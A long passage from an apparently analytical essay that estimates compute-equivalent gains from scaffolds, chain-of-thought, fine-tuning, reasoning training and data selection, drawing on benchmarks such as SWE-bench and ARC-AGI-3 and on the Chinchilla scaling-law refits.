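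The second estimate uses the line-fitting method on models that Lanham and colleagues (2023) tested with and without chain-of-thought on eight datasets. The CEG was 2 on HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of a passage, 1.7 on the science questions of OpenBookQA, and between 1.2 and 1.5 on five others. On the eighth dataset, the algebra test Aqua, the method gave a meaningless value of 0.05.

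Part of the difference arises because the largest PaLM model was undertrained, which made it a weak baseline. By the Chinchilla formula, well-planned training could have closed the loss gap between the 62- and 540-billion-parameter models with about 3 times the compute instead of 9. This lowers the estimate of 9 to about 3 and the estimate of 67 to about 19. The same correction lowers both GPT-3 figures of 26 in the table, for few-shot prompting and for verification, to about 9. It would raise the retrieval figure of 43, because the smallest RETRO model was trained on far more text than it needed. All of these corrections are as rough as the one for Toolformer.

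The tasks explain much of the rest. Word problems and letter puzzles need several successive steps, so written reasoning should help with them. Most of Lanham and colleagues' datasets are multiple-choice tests of knowledge or common sense, and a model that doesn't know a fact will rarely find it by reasoning. Aqua, the most mathematical of the eight, has no CEG, but it supports this explanation because chain-of-thought raised the 175-billion-parameter model's score by more than 10 points. Larger models also tend to gain more, and PaLM went up to 540 billion parameters.

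Davidson and colleagues also selected the two sets of numbers differently. They took the tasks with the largest gains from the PaLM results, noting that the other maths benchmarks improved less, but reported all eight datasets for the later models. Lanham and colleagues also had no reason to choose tests on which the technique does well, because they were studying whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answer. The second estimate is therefore the better guide to a typical task, though it too depends on a line through two points. A gain of several times is still plausible for multi-step maths.

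### Why most scaffolds got no estimate

LATS is the only scaffold in the survey with a CEG. Many of the others do tasks that no bare model can attempt, and the agents failed some tasks too. Kinniment and colleagues (2023) tested four agents on tasks that an AI system would need in order to copy itself and acquire resources. The agents could find a password in a file system, but none created a Bitcoin wallet. A CEG cannot describe a result in which the agent and the bare model both score zero.

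Other scaffolds worked on tasks that a model can at least attempt without them, but their inventors had not run a series of models of different sizes. Tree of Thoughts has the model propose several partial solutions, rate them and search among them. Yao and colleagues (2023) tested it on small crosswords, creative writing and Game of 24, where the player must make 24 from four given numbers. Their comparison with other prompting methods showed that it worked, but not how much extra training would have produced the same gain. Parsel, which breaks a programming problem into small functions and searches for a combination that passes the tests, solved 25.5% of the problems in a benchmark called APPS, compared with 14.5% for the best result from AlphaCode or Codex, an OpenAI programming model. Davidson and colleagues had too little data to estimate the equivalent training for either scaffold.

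### One model in several scaffolds

Researchers have since compared scaffolds with each other many more times, though still not often under controlled conditions. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) notes that papers routinely report gains over base models but rarely measure how much of the gain comes from the scaffold and how much from the model.

The most data comes from SWE-bench, which tests whether a system can fix real bugs in open-source software. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) examined its public leaderboard. Among models that appear with at least two scaffolds, the median gap between a model's scores with its best and worst scaffolds is 15.6 percentage points. The gap is 29.8 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which appears with nine scaffolds. The median gap between the best and worst models using the same scaffold is 12 points.

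These ranges exaggerate the effect somewhat. When the same team submitted the same scaffold and model more than once, the results differed by a median of 5.4 points, and in one case by 23, probably because the team had improved its scaffold between submissions. The analysis also splits the scores into a scaffold effect, with a range of 37.6 points, and a model effect, with a range of 47.9. The split fits the data almost perfectly, but a good fit was nearly guaranteed because it estimates 16 numbers from 20 results. The safer conclusion is only that scaffold and model choice mattered to a similar degree on this leaderboard.

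Controlled experiments support this. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* found differences of up to 28 points between scaffolds running the same model, Claude Opus 4.7, on GAIA's middle difficulty level. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) changed only the scaffold setting on τ-bench, a simulated customer-service test, and GPT-4o's average score fell from 0.667 to 0.400. The drop equals four of 15 tasks, and chance alone can change a score in this test by about two tasks.

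The largest differences are on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, launched it in March 2026 with a deliberately simple scaffold (usually called a "harness" there). OpenAI's models did very poorly at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 0.43% for GPT-5.5, and the later GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%.

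OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of this to the scaffold. The scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record of play exceeded 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped moves with summaries (compaction). On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that it leaves out provider-specific settings to keep the comparison between companies fair.

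ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score was 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with a "provider adapter" that preserves reasoning and uses compaction. The size of the gain depends heavily on how much the model reasons before each move. Across six reasoning settings, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% with the adapter and between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard scaffold. The adapter added 36 points at the highest setting and about 80 at the "low" one. Runs with the adapter also cost less at every setting, presumably because the model did not have to repeat its thinking. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised OpenAI for advertising the higher score, but both scores are accurate for the same model under different conditions.

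*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% without it. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with the adapter and 49.8% without it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2% on the standard scaffold, so the choice of scaffold can decide which company appears to be ahead.

| Model | Benchmark | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
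| GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC-AGI-3, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | ARC-AGI-3 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | ARC-AGI-3 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench | 33.6% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4o | τ-bench, 15 tasks | 40.0% | 66.7% |

Changing the scaffold reorders models more often on some benchmarks than on others. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely the rankings of the same models agree across scaffolds, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether a system can reproduce the results of scientific papers, and 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, which tests web browsing. The second figure is very uncertain, with a plausible range from almost 0 to 0.58.

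Two scaffolds can also get the same score while solving different tasks. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.5 in two scaffolds on CORE-Bench, and the model scored 82.1% in both. A CEG for switching between them would be exactly 1, yet their outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. In *ReCreate* (2026), five scaffolds running GPT-4o solved 184 of 300 SWE-bench problems between them, while the best alone solved 147. The paper treats the other 37 as problems that a better scaffold could solve. Some of those 37 may have been solved by luck, because five attempts with a single scaffold would also solve more problems than one attempt.

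### Converting the recent results into compute

None of these recent differences can be turned into a reliable CEG. The companies have not disclosed how much compute went into the models, and successive models differ in much more than compute.

On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra with the adapter scored 99.9%, while GPT-6.2 Astra without it scored 70.3%. Under the survey's rule for comparing pairs, the adapter's CEG must be larger than the ratio of the two models' training compute. But nobody outside OpenAI knows that ratio. If GPT-6.2 is mostly GPT-6 with further post-training, the ratio could be close to 1, which would make this lower bound almost uninformative.

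Fitting a curve doesn't help either. With the standard scaffold, scores rose from 0.43% to 7.8% to 62.7% over three OpenAI models. If extra pretraining compute caused all of that rise, the benchmark would be very responsive to compute, and even a 37-point gain might correspond to a modest multiple, but if reinforcement learning caused most of it, the multiple could be far larger. The score of 100% also can't be converted, because an S-shaped curve never reaches 100% and the formula would return an infinite amount of compute.

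### When later models learn the technique

An improvement's CEG depends on the baseline, which changes as developers train new models. The prompting trick from the first section raised a score from 40 to 45 and had a CEG of 3.2. Suppose the trick is to ask for step-by-step reasoning, and the developer then trains the next model to reason that way without being asked. The new model scores 45 with or without the prompt, so the prompt's CEG falls to 1. The five-point gain now comes from training, and anyone adding up the sources of progress must avoid counting it under both prompting and training. This is roughly what happened to chain-of-thought prompting when companies began to train reasoning models.

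The choice of coding scaffold also seems to matter less for newer models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collected SWE-bench results in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranges from 33.6% to 53.6% across several scaffolds, a narrower selection than the full leaderboard. Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 range only from 73.2% to 77.6%. Higher scores leave less room to improve, but moving from the worst scaffold to the best also removed a smaller share of failures, 16% for the newer models compared with 30% for the older one. With Opus 4.5, a scaffold of about 100 lines of code scored within a point of the most elaborate one. The comparison is loose because it covers only three scaffolds for the newer models and mixes two versions of Opus.

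*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* tested a prediction, made before the experiment, that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, and found no such trend. On the harder questions, the strongest of the three Anthropic models gained the most from a structured scaffold. The advantage of using several cooperating agents appeared in Anthropic's models but not in Google's or OpenAI's, which suggests that how a company trains its models matters more than how capable they are.

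Training can make a model more dependent on its scaffold. OpenAI trains its models with compaction and with their earlier reasoning kept in context, and the standard ARC-AGI-3 scaffold lacked both. Part of GPT-5.6 Sol's improvement therefore came from restoring features it was trained with, and a model with different training might have gained less. *AgencyBench* (2026) found that Claude 4.5 Opus did 20.5% better in Anthropic's own scaffold than in the benchmark's, and suggests that training may have adapted the model to it. Two Chinese models, GLM-4.6 and Minimax-M2, also improved in Anthropic's scaffold, by 10.6% and 8.6%. These percentages are imprecise because the test used only ten scenarios.

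Models have also begun to do some of what programmers once built into scaffolds. In 2023, Wang and colleagues wrote Voyager, a Minecraft scaffold with a library where the model saved code for later use. In 2026, GPT-6 Astra still needed ARC Prize's scaffold to run its code, but it wrote its own library for each game. For a maze with guards and patrols, it wrote one program to find a route, another to handle combat and a third to predict where the patrols would go.

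## Gains from fine-tuning and reasoning training

Chain-of-thought started as a prompting technique, and developers later trained models to reason in writing without being told to. This kind of training changes the model's parameters, so its effects persist across prompts. It also produced the highest figure in the 2023 survey's summary table, a CEG above 3,900.

### How models learn after pretraining

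Supervised fine-tuning continues training a model to predict the next token, using a small set of examples of good behaviour. For a chatbot, these are requests paired with answers written by people.

Writing good answers is slow, and people find it easier to say which of two answers is better, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses comparisons. The model generates several answers to a request, people rank them, and the developer uses the rankings to train a reward model, like the scoring model in WebGPT. The original model then generates many more answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

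In some fields, a program can check a model's outputs. For example, a developer can let a model attempt thousands of coding problems, run the programs it writes, discard those that fail and fine-tune the model on the rest.

Reinforcement learning on problems with verifiable answers also trains the model on its wrong solutions. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), a model writes 16 solutions to each maths problem. A correct solution scores 1 and a wrong one 0. Training makes solutions that score above the average of the 16 more likely and those below it less likely, with a weight based on the distance from the average. If four are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct solution has a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one a weight of −0.25, before some rescaling. The model learns nothing from a problem it always solves or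 never solves. OpenAI's o1 and later reasoning models learned in broadly this way to write a long chain of thought before answering.

### InstructGPT

To make InstructGPT, OpenAI trained GPT-3 to follow instructions by fine-tuning it on about 13,000 demonstrations and then applying RLHF (Ouyang et al., 2022). Davidson and colleagues estimate that the two stages together took about 0.3% of the compute used for pretraining.

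The figure of 3,900 comes from ratings by people who compared the models' answers. Supervised fine-tuning raised the ratings of a prompted GPT-3 more than a 30-fold increase in model size did. RLHF then raised them more than a 130-fold increase in size did. For GPT-3 models, these size ratios are also ratios of training compute, and multiplying them gives 3,900.

Multiplying the 30-fold gain from fine-tuning by the 130-fold gain from RLHF assumes that fine-tuning is worth as much to a large model as to a small one. Suppose a small model with RLHF matches a fine-tuned model that had 130 times the compute. The total is 3,900 only if that larger fine-tuned model matches a prompted model with 30 times as much compute again. Nobody could have checked this, because the models ranged from 1.3 to 175 billion parameters, a factor of about 130, and the prompted model would have needed about 5 trillion.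 OpenAI has said that GPT-4 benefits less from fine-tuning than GPT-3.5, as Lifland and colleagues mention, which is some reason to doubt the assumption. A footnote to the estimate gives a different total, 4 × 130 = 520. The models came in three sizes, with steps of about 4 and 30 between them, so the two totals may use different steps.

RLHF had also trained the model to improve these ratings, so Davidson and colleagues call the estimate overly optimistic. On TruthfulQA and two sets of summarisation tasks, the smallest InstructGPT beat the largest GPT-3, so the CEG is above 130. The largest GPT-3 was undertrained, and correcting for this with the Chinchilla formula lowers the figure to about 50. On many other language benchmarks, InstructGPT did little or no better than GPT-3, so the CEG is close to 1. This suggests that the training mostly taught the model to do what people ask and added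 little knowledge.

### Self-generated puzzles and Orca

Haluptzok and colleagues (2022) had language models write coding puzzles and then solve them. A Python interpreter checked the solutions, the models trained on the correct ones, and the process repeated. Fine-tuning on a million puzzles took about 0.04% of the compute used for pretraining. The smallest model (125 million parameters) then outperformed the largest (2.7 billion) without fine-tuning, so the CEG is above 22. This result counts a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts succeeds, and the gain is considerably larger with ten attempts.

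The baseline had no fine-tuning for coding, so some of the gain may come from practice with the format. In a separate experiment, a small model solved 7.5% of problems before fine-tuning, 21.5% after training on a larger model's unchecked solutions and 38.2% after training on checked ones, so checking more than doubled the improvement. Checking requires a task where a program can verify solutions, although Huang and colleagues (2022) improved question answering without a checker by training a model on the answers it gave most consistently.

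Orca is a 13-billion-parameter model that Mukherjee and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned on detailed explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It roughly matched ChatGPT on a broad range of tests. Davidson and colleagues put its CEG at about 10. They did not know how much compute OpenAI had used for ChatGPT, so they assumed it was between 4 and 24 times Orca's and took the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale. The estimate is too low because ChatGPT had also been through instruction training, which makes it a stronger baseline than a plain model.

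A bigger problem is that Orca's figure leaves out the compute used to train its teacher, GPT-4. By the usual estimate, GPT-4 took about 250 times as much training compute as Orca. If all of that counted, Orca would have used some 25 times as much compute as the ChatGPT model it matched. This is too harsh, because OpenAI trained GPT-4 for other reasons and it can teach any number of models. But the method may be unable to produce a better model than the best existing teacher, and nobody has shown with Orca that it can. The essay in Epoch AI's newsletter gives the simpler example of DistilBERT, a compressed version of the language model BERT that kept 97% of BERT's abilities for 3% of the training compute. The saving is more than 30-fold for someone who already has BERT, but a developer starting from nothing would need 103% of BERT's training compute.

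### How much reasoning training was worth

In August 2025 Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated the gain from the first reasoning models by reading compute off a fitted curve, as in the Minerva estimates. Their S-shaped curve relates the pretraining compute of OpenAI's GPT models to their scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. On this curve, o1's score matches about 9 times the compute of GPT-4o, the model OpenAI probably built o1 from. The same method also gave gains on the order of 10 times on difficult MATH problems and on a mock version of the AIME, a school maths competition.

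Ho and Berg think the reasoning models took less than 20% more training compute than GPT-4o. Counting the extra compute would therefore lower the gain from 9x to no less than 7.5x.

They had too few models to fit curves for DeepSeek, Grok or Qwen, and no compute estimates for Gemini. For Anthropic, they assumed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training, and again found a gain of about 10x, with individual results from 1x to 100x. Claude 3.7 can answer with or without a long period of thinking, so they could separate the effect of training from that of longer thinking. Each contributed a factor of roughly 3, and the two multiply to give the total of about 10.

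Even that division probably overstates the gain from training. With extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5, and turning it on multiplied its output by another 10 to 20. Users pay for those tokens with every question, and Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* points out that this cost, unlike a training cost, does not shrink as more people use the model. A CEG of 10 for a reasoning model therefore comes partly from extra computation when the model is used.

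Another error has the opposite effect, making the estimated gain from reasoning too low. The later GPT models had better pretraining methods as well as more compute, but the curve attributes all of their improvement to compute, which makes extra pretraining look more effective than it was. The benchmark questions may also have leaked into training data. Ho and Berg compared o3 with GPT-4o, but o3 may derive from GPT-4.1. They consider the estimates highly uncertain, but fairly strong evidence of a very large improvement on some benchmarks.

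The gain extended beyond maths and science. In Epoch AI's collection, only about 10% of benchmarks showed essentially no improvement from reasoning, and scores on most rose by more than 5 percentage points. Scores barely changed on GeoBench, which tests whether models can identify where a photograph was taken, and on a test of creative fiction. OpenAI reportedly found little improvement in personal writing either. Ho and Berg suspect that reasoning training helps most where answers are easy to check, but they note exceptions. Because benchmarks consist largely of checkable tasks, the share of real work that gained nothing could well be higher than 10%.

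Later trends are consistent with this. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best models' scores on its general index rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. The timing matches only roughly, because OpenAI did not release o1-preview until September 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and maths. It found none on a fourth, a machine-learning test that allows five attempts and no outside tools. However, that measure had only about a year of earlier data.

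### Annual rates

The most widely quoted figure for how fast post-training improves each year comes from a footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). Anthropic estimates there that each year training compute grows by a factor of 4.2, better algorithms add a factor of 2.8, and post-training enhancements add a factor of 3, which multiply to about 35. It calls the 3 an "informal estimate" and does not explain how it arrived at it.

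Anthropic used the estimate of 35-fold growth a year to set a capability threshold that would require stronger security. AI would reach the threshold if it could fit two years of such growth, or about 1,000-fold, into one year. If post-training had contributed a factor of 10 a year instead of 3, the threshold would have been about 14,000-fold. In 2026, Anthropic reworded the threshold as compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one.

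The 2025 policy also required new tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute or after six months of improvements in fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolds. Anthropic measured these improvements in months because it had no metric for them. At a rate of threefold growth per year, six months amounts to a factor of only 1.7.

Lifland and colleagues, working for the risk-assessment group SaferAI, tried to calculate how quickly a leaked or openly released model would become more capable as people found new ways to enhance it. They began by guessing a CEG for each technique on an "average task". They chose 30 for InstructGPT, which had a CEG of 3,900 on one measure and no gain on many others.

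They also guessed how well each technique adds to earlier ones of the same kind, and expressed this as an exponent between 0 and 1. Toolformer, with a CEG of 7 and an exponent of 0.3, multiplies the total for tools by 7^0.3, or about 1.8. Orca and the coding puzzles have an exponent of 0, so they add nothing. They combined the totals for tools, prompting, scaffolds, answer selection and training data by counting the largest in full, raising the second largest to the power 0.6, the third to 0.36 and so on. The combined gain grew about tenfold a year.

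The constant 0.6 is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. The last column below applies their formula to their final totals, from late 2023.

| Constant | Growth per year | Combined gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 times | 1,200 |
| 0.45 | 6 times | 5,700 |
| 0.6 | 10 times | 45,000 |
| 0.8 | 40 times | 2,400,000 |

A 45,000-fold gain is hard to believe. It implies that GPT-3 with all of these techniques would match a plain model trained with about 700 times GPT-4's compute. Part of the gain comes from an error in the running total for training data, which jumps from 30 to 134 at the coding puzzles even though an exponent of 0 should have left it unchanged. Correcting this gives about 19,000, which is still implausible.

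Lifland and colleagues cautioned against taking the tenfold rate too seriously and concluded that the published data were insufficient. Few papers test techniques in combination. In the one case they could check, the scaffolds LATS and ReAct combined much better than they had expected. The papers also use different base models, and researchers were using more compute on enhancements over time, so the trend reflects increased compute as well as better techniques. The trend also cannot continue indefinitely on a fixed model. They consider it practically impossible for any enhancement to bring GPT-2 up to GPT-4's level in competitive programming. They recommended testing many combinations of techniques on the same base models.

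Ho explains in an essay for Epoch AI that companies disclose too little about post-training compute for anyone to work out a trend. His guess of 10 times a year, with a range of 2 to 50, covers pretraining and post-training together.

### When post-training takes much of the compute

The CEG compares models with the same training compute, which is simple when the improvement costs almost nothing. Once reinforcement learning uses a substantial amount, that amount belongs in the calculation. If pretraining takes C, reinforcement learning takes R, and a plain model would need C' to do as well, then:

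CEG = C' / (C + R)

Suppose C' is ten times C. If R is 3.75% of C, the CEG is 9.6 and the correction hardly matters. If R equals C, the CEG falls to 5, and if R is three times C, it falls to 2.5.

Khatri and colleagues estimated the 3.75% figure for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model whose reinforcement learning took 100,000 GPU-hours. They also report that OpenAI increased reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold from o1 to o3. If o1's share was as large as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, o3's would have been more than a third, above the 20% that Ho and Berg assumed. OpenAI has not published the share for either model.

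Post-training has since become a main route to better models. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months improved its models through post-training alone. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes GPT-5 as smaller than GPT-4.5, with more post-training but less total training compute. In the most extreme case, a vendor's blog post, Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), reports that Cursor, which makes programming software, used more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than had gone into pretraining the base model.

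The same amount of compute also takes more chip time in reinforcement learning than in pretraining, because a model in reinforcement learning spends much of its time writing solutions, which uses chips less efficiently. Epoch AI's *R and D vs training compute* assumes that chips reach 5–20% of their peak speed in reinforcement learning and 15–35% in pretraining. At the midpoints of these ranges, an operation takes twice as much chip time in reinforcement learning.

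*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that RLHF and reinforcement learning on verifiable answers are important but not really quantifiable as efficiency gains. That seems too strong for tasks on which larger plain models also improve, such as the summarisation tests for InstructGPT, but it is more persuasive for tasks on which plain models stop improving with size.

The same difficulty arises in comparing one method of reinforcement learning with another. Khatri and colleagues ran experiments totalling more than 400,000 GPU-hours and found that the share of problems solved follows an S-shaped curve as this compute grows. Rearranged, their formula gives the compute needed to reach a success rate R:

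compute = C_mid × ((R − R₀) / (A − R))^(1/B)

Here R₀ is the success rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets the steepness. With R₀ = 0, A = 0.6 and B = 1, reaching a success rate of 0.3 takes C_mid of compute, 0.5 takes five times as much, 0.59 takes 59 times as much, and 0.6 can't be reached with any amount.

Some improvements, such as letting the chips that generate solutions keep working while others update the model, only make the model approach the ceiling faster, so a compute multiple describes them well. Other improvements raise the ceiling. When Khatri and colleagues used more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer, the ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. The old method would never reach 0.55, so the compute-equivalent gain at that level is infinite, even from a minor technical fix.

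The value of reinforcement learning also depends on the pretraining that precedes it. In the chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, models with more pretraining improved faster with each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning therefore rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. A language model with a billion parameters, trained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text, also improved faster after longer pretraining. A CEG for reinforcement learning measured on one base model may therefore be wrong for a better one, even if the method is identical.

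## Gains from choosing data and balancing it against model size

A developer can also make pretraining more efficient without changing the model's design, either by training a smaller model on more text with the same compute or by choosing better text. Rebalancing size against text adds no compute to a training run, although Google's researchers needed more than 400 runs to find the right balance.

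### Dividing a fixed budget

The Chinchilla formula for the loss has the general form:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that no model can remove. The next term is the penalty for having only N parameters, and the last is the penalty for training on only D tokens. Training takes about 6ND operations, so a fixed budget C also fixes the product of N and D, and doubling the model means halving the text. The loss is lowest when a 1% increase in model size would help exactly as much as a 1% increase in text, which happens when αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Combining this with C = 6ND gives the best split:

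N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). If α and β are about equal, both exponents are about one half, and size and text should grow at the same rate.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, recommended training very large models on relatively little text and stopping well before the loss levels off. Given ten times the compute, a developer following them would make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, recommended increasing both by the same factor, about 3.2 in this case. They trained models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and estimated the best split by tracking the lowest loss reached at each level of compute, by comparing models of many sizes on nine fixed budgets,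 and by fitting the formula above. These methods gave exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 for the growth of model size with compute, compared with 0.73 for Kaplan and colleagues.

Part of the disagreement comes from the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers lower it gradually, and a model reaches its best loss only once the rate is low. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all their models, so they measured losses for small amounts of text partway through longer runs, when the rate was still high. This made training on little text look worse than it is, so they overestimated how much text small budgets need and underestimated how quickly that need grows as budgets rise. Their models were also small, many with fewer than 100 million parameters.

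Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text, compared with Gopher's 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, compared with 60.0% for Gopher, and did better in 51 of the 57 subjects. It also takes much less compute to run. The comparison does not perfectly isolate the effect of balancing data and model size, because Chinchilla also had a slightly different tokenizer and a better optimiser (the rule for updating parameters), and the better optimiser lowers the loss by itself.

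### What rebalancing would have saved on GPT-3

The earlier estimate that a better-balanced model could have matched GPT-3's loss with a third of the compute comes from this formula. With Hoffmann and colleagues' published coefficients, GPT-3's 175 billion parameters give a penalty of 0.061 and its 300 billion tokens give a penalty of 0.251. Adding these to the formula's constant, 1.69, gives a loss of 2.00. The penalty for too little text is about four times the penalty for too small a model, so OpenAI could have reached the same loss with less compute by training a smaller model on more text.

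Reaching the same loss as GPT-3 takes the least compute when the penalties are 0.141 for model size and 0.171 for training text. This requires about 15 billion parameters and 1.2 trillion tokens, or 1.06 × 10^23 FLOP. GPT-3 used 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, so the gain is a 3.0-fold reduction in training compute.

But these coefficients have errors. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the training runs from a figure in the original paper, reading each loss from the colour of its dot. They found that the published formula fits the runs poorly, for two reasons. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded the exponent for text from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the text penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. Their fitting program had also stopped too early, as one of the lead authors confirmed. The refitted formula is:

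L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

Repeating the calculation for GPT-3 with each set of coefficients gives these results:

| Coefficients | Best model size | Training text | Tokens per parameter | Compute saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published, rounded | 15 billion | 1.2 trillion | 79 | 3.0 times |
| Original, unrounded | 20 billion | 1.06 trillion | 52 | 2.4 times |
| Refitted | 41 billion | 0.78 trillion | 19 | 1.6 times |

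The published and refitted formulas predict almost the same loss for GPT-3, 2.00 and 2.01, but their estimates of how much compute OpenAI could have saved differ by nearly a factor of two. In the refit, more of the loss is unavoidable and less of it comes from the shortage of text, so adding text helps less. A scaling law can therefore predict a model's loss well and still give a poor estimate of a CEG.

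The refit is probably closer to the truth. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, which agrees with the refit and with Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods, whereas their published formula implies about 70 at that scale. The 1.6 figure is still imprecise, because the data come from a picture and the refitted coefficient of 2,085 has a standard error of 1,293.

The choice of formula also affects CEGs that use GPT-3 as an undertrained baseline. Dividing Toolformer's lower bound of about 20 by the factor by which GPT-3's training compute could have been reduced gives about 7 with the published formula and about 12 with the refit.

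The gain also depends on what developers would have done otherwise. Using the rounded coefficients, Gundlach and colleagues calculate that switching from Kaplan's advice to Chinchilla's gives a gain of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the figure they use in their estimate of total progress. At GPT-3's compute, their formula gives about 11, because Kaplan's advice would have meant a model with some 510 billion parameters and only 100 billion tokens. The refit gives about 5. OpenAI did not follow the advice that strictly, so it would have gained less from switching. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know which recipe many developers used.

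The advice on balancing data and model size is better supported than any of these multiples. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) varied the original analysis in several ways and found that the recommended balance held up. But *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that choices about training, evaluation and curve fitting can lead to significantly different conclusions, and that papers often leave out the details needed to check their conclusions.

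### How developers choose and mix text

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats data as a driver of progress separate from compute and algorithms. Most estimates of algorithmic progress don't separate out the effect of data, so they include gains that came from better text.

Most training text starts as web pages, usually from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Developers extract the text from each page and remove obvious spam. Deduplication then removes copies and near-copies, which would otherwise use up compute and make the model more likely to memorise them. Filtering keeps only the documents that a rule or a small model rates as good. Developers also set mixture weights, the shares of the training text that come from each source, such as web pages, books or code. They can choose these by judgement or by training small models on different mixtures.

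Synthetic text, which a model writes for training, can restate existing content. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (Apple, 2025) describes Nemotron-CC, a dataset in which 1.9 trillion of the 6.3 trillion tokens are rephrased web documents. The dataset's makers rephrased the worst documents once and the best in five styles, which increased the share of good text.

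In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) tested many of these steps by changing only the training text while keeping the model design and training recipe fixed at each of five scales. They scored the models on up to 53 tests. Their main measure averages 22 of these, rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 100. Using better text extraction on the raw pages, instead of the text that Common Crawl supplies, raised a 1.4-billion-parameter model's score by more than 3 points.

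Filtering helped most with a very simple classifier. Li and colleagues trained one to distinguish ordinary web pages from two kinds of good example, instruction-and-answer data and popular answers from the Reddit forum ELI5, and kept the top 10% of documents. This worked better than asking a language model whether each document was useful. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 41.0 with these examples, but only 35.7 when Wikipedia articles were used as the good examples instead.

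The steps also interact, so adding sources that improve a weak dataset can make a better one worse. Adding books, Wikipedia, code and other sources to the older web dataset C4 raised the score by 2.2 points, but adding them to the new filtered dataset lowered it by 1.2.

### How much better data was worth

Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion tokens of mostly filtered web text, with some maths and code. It scored 64% on MMLU, close to the 66% of Meta's Llama 3 8B, and roughly matched that model's average across all 53 tests. Llama 3 8B used 6.6 times as much training compute. An earlier model, trained on 280 billion tokens, beat Llama 2 7B by 5 points on MMLU with a seventh of the compute.

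The factor of 6.6 overstates what the data contributed. Because a small model is cheap to run, Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter, which is far more than is compute-optimal. If both models had reached their predicted losses with the best split of compute between model size and text, the factor would be about 4 by the published Chinchilla formula and 2.6 by the refit. This correction is rough, since neither formula covers such extreme ratios of tokens to parameters. Li and colleagues' models also did worse on code and maths than on language tasks.

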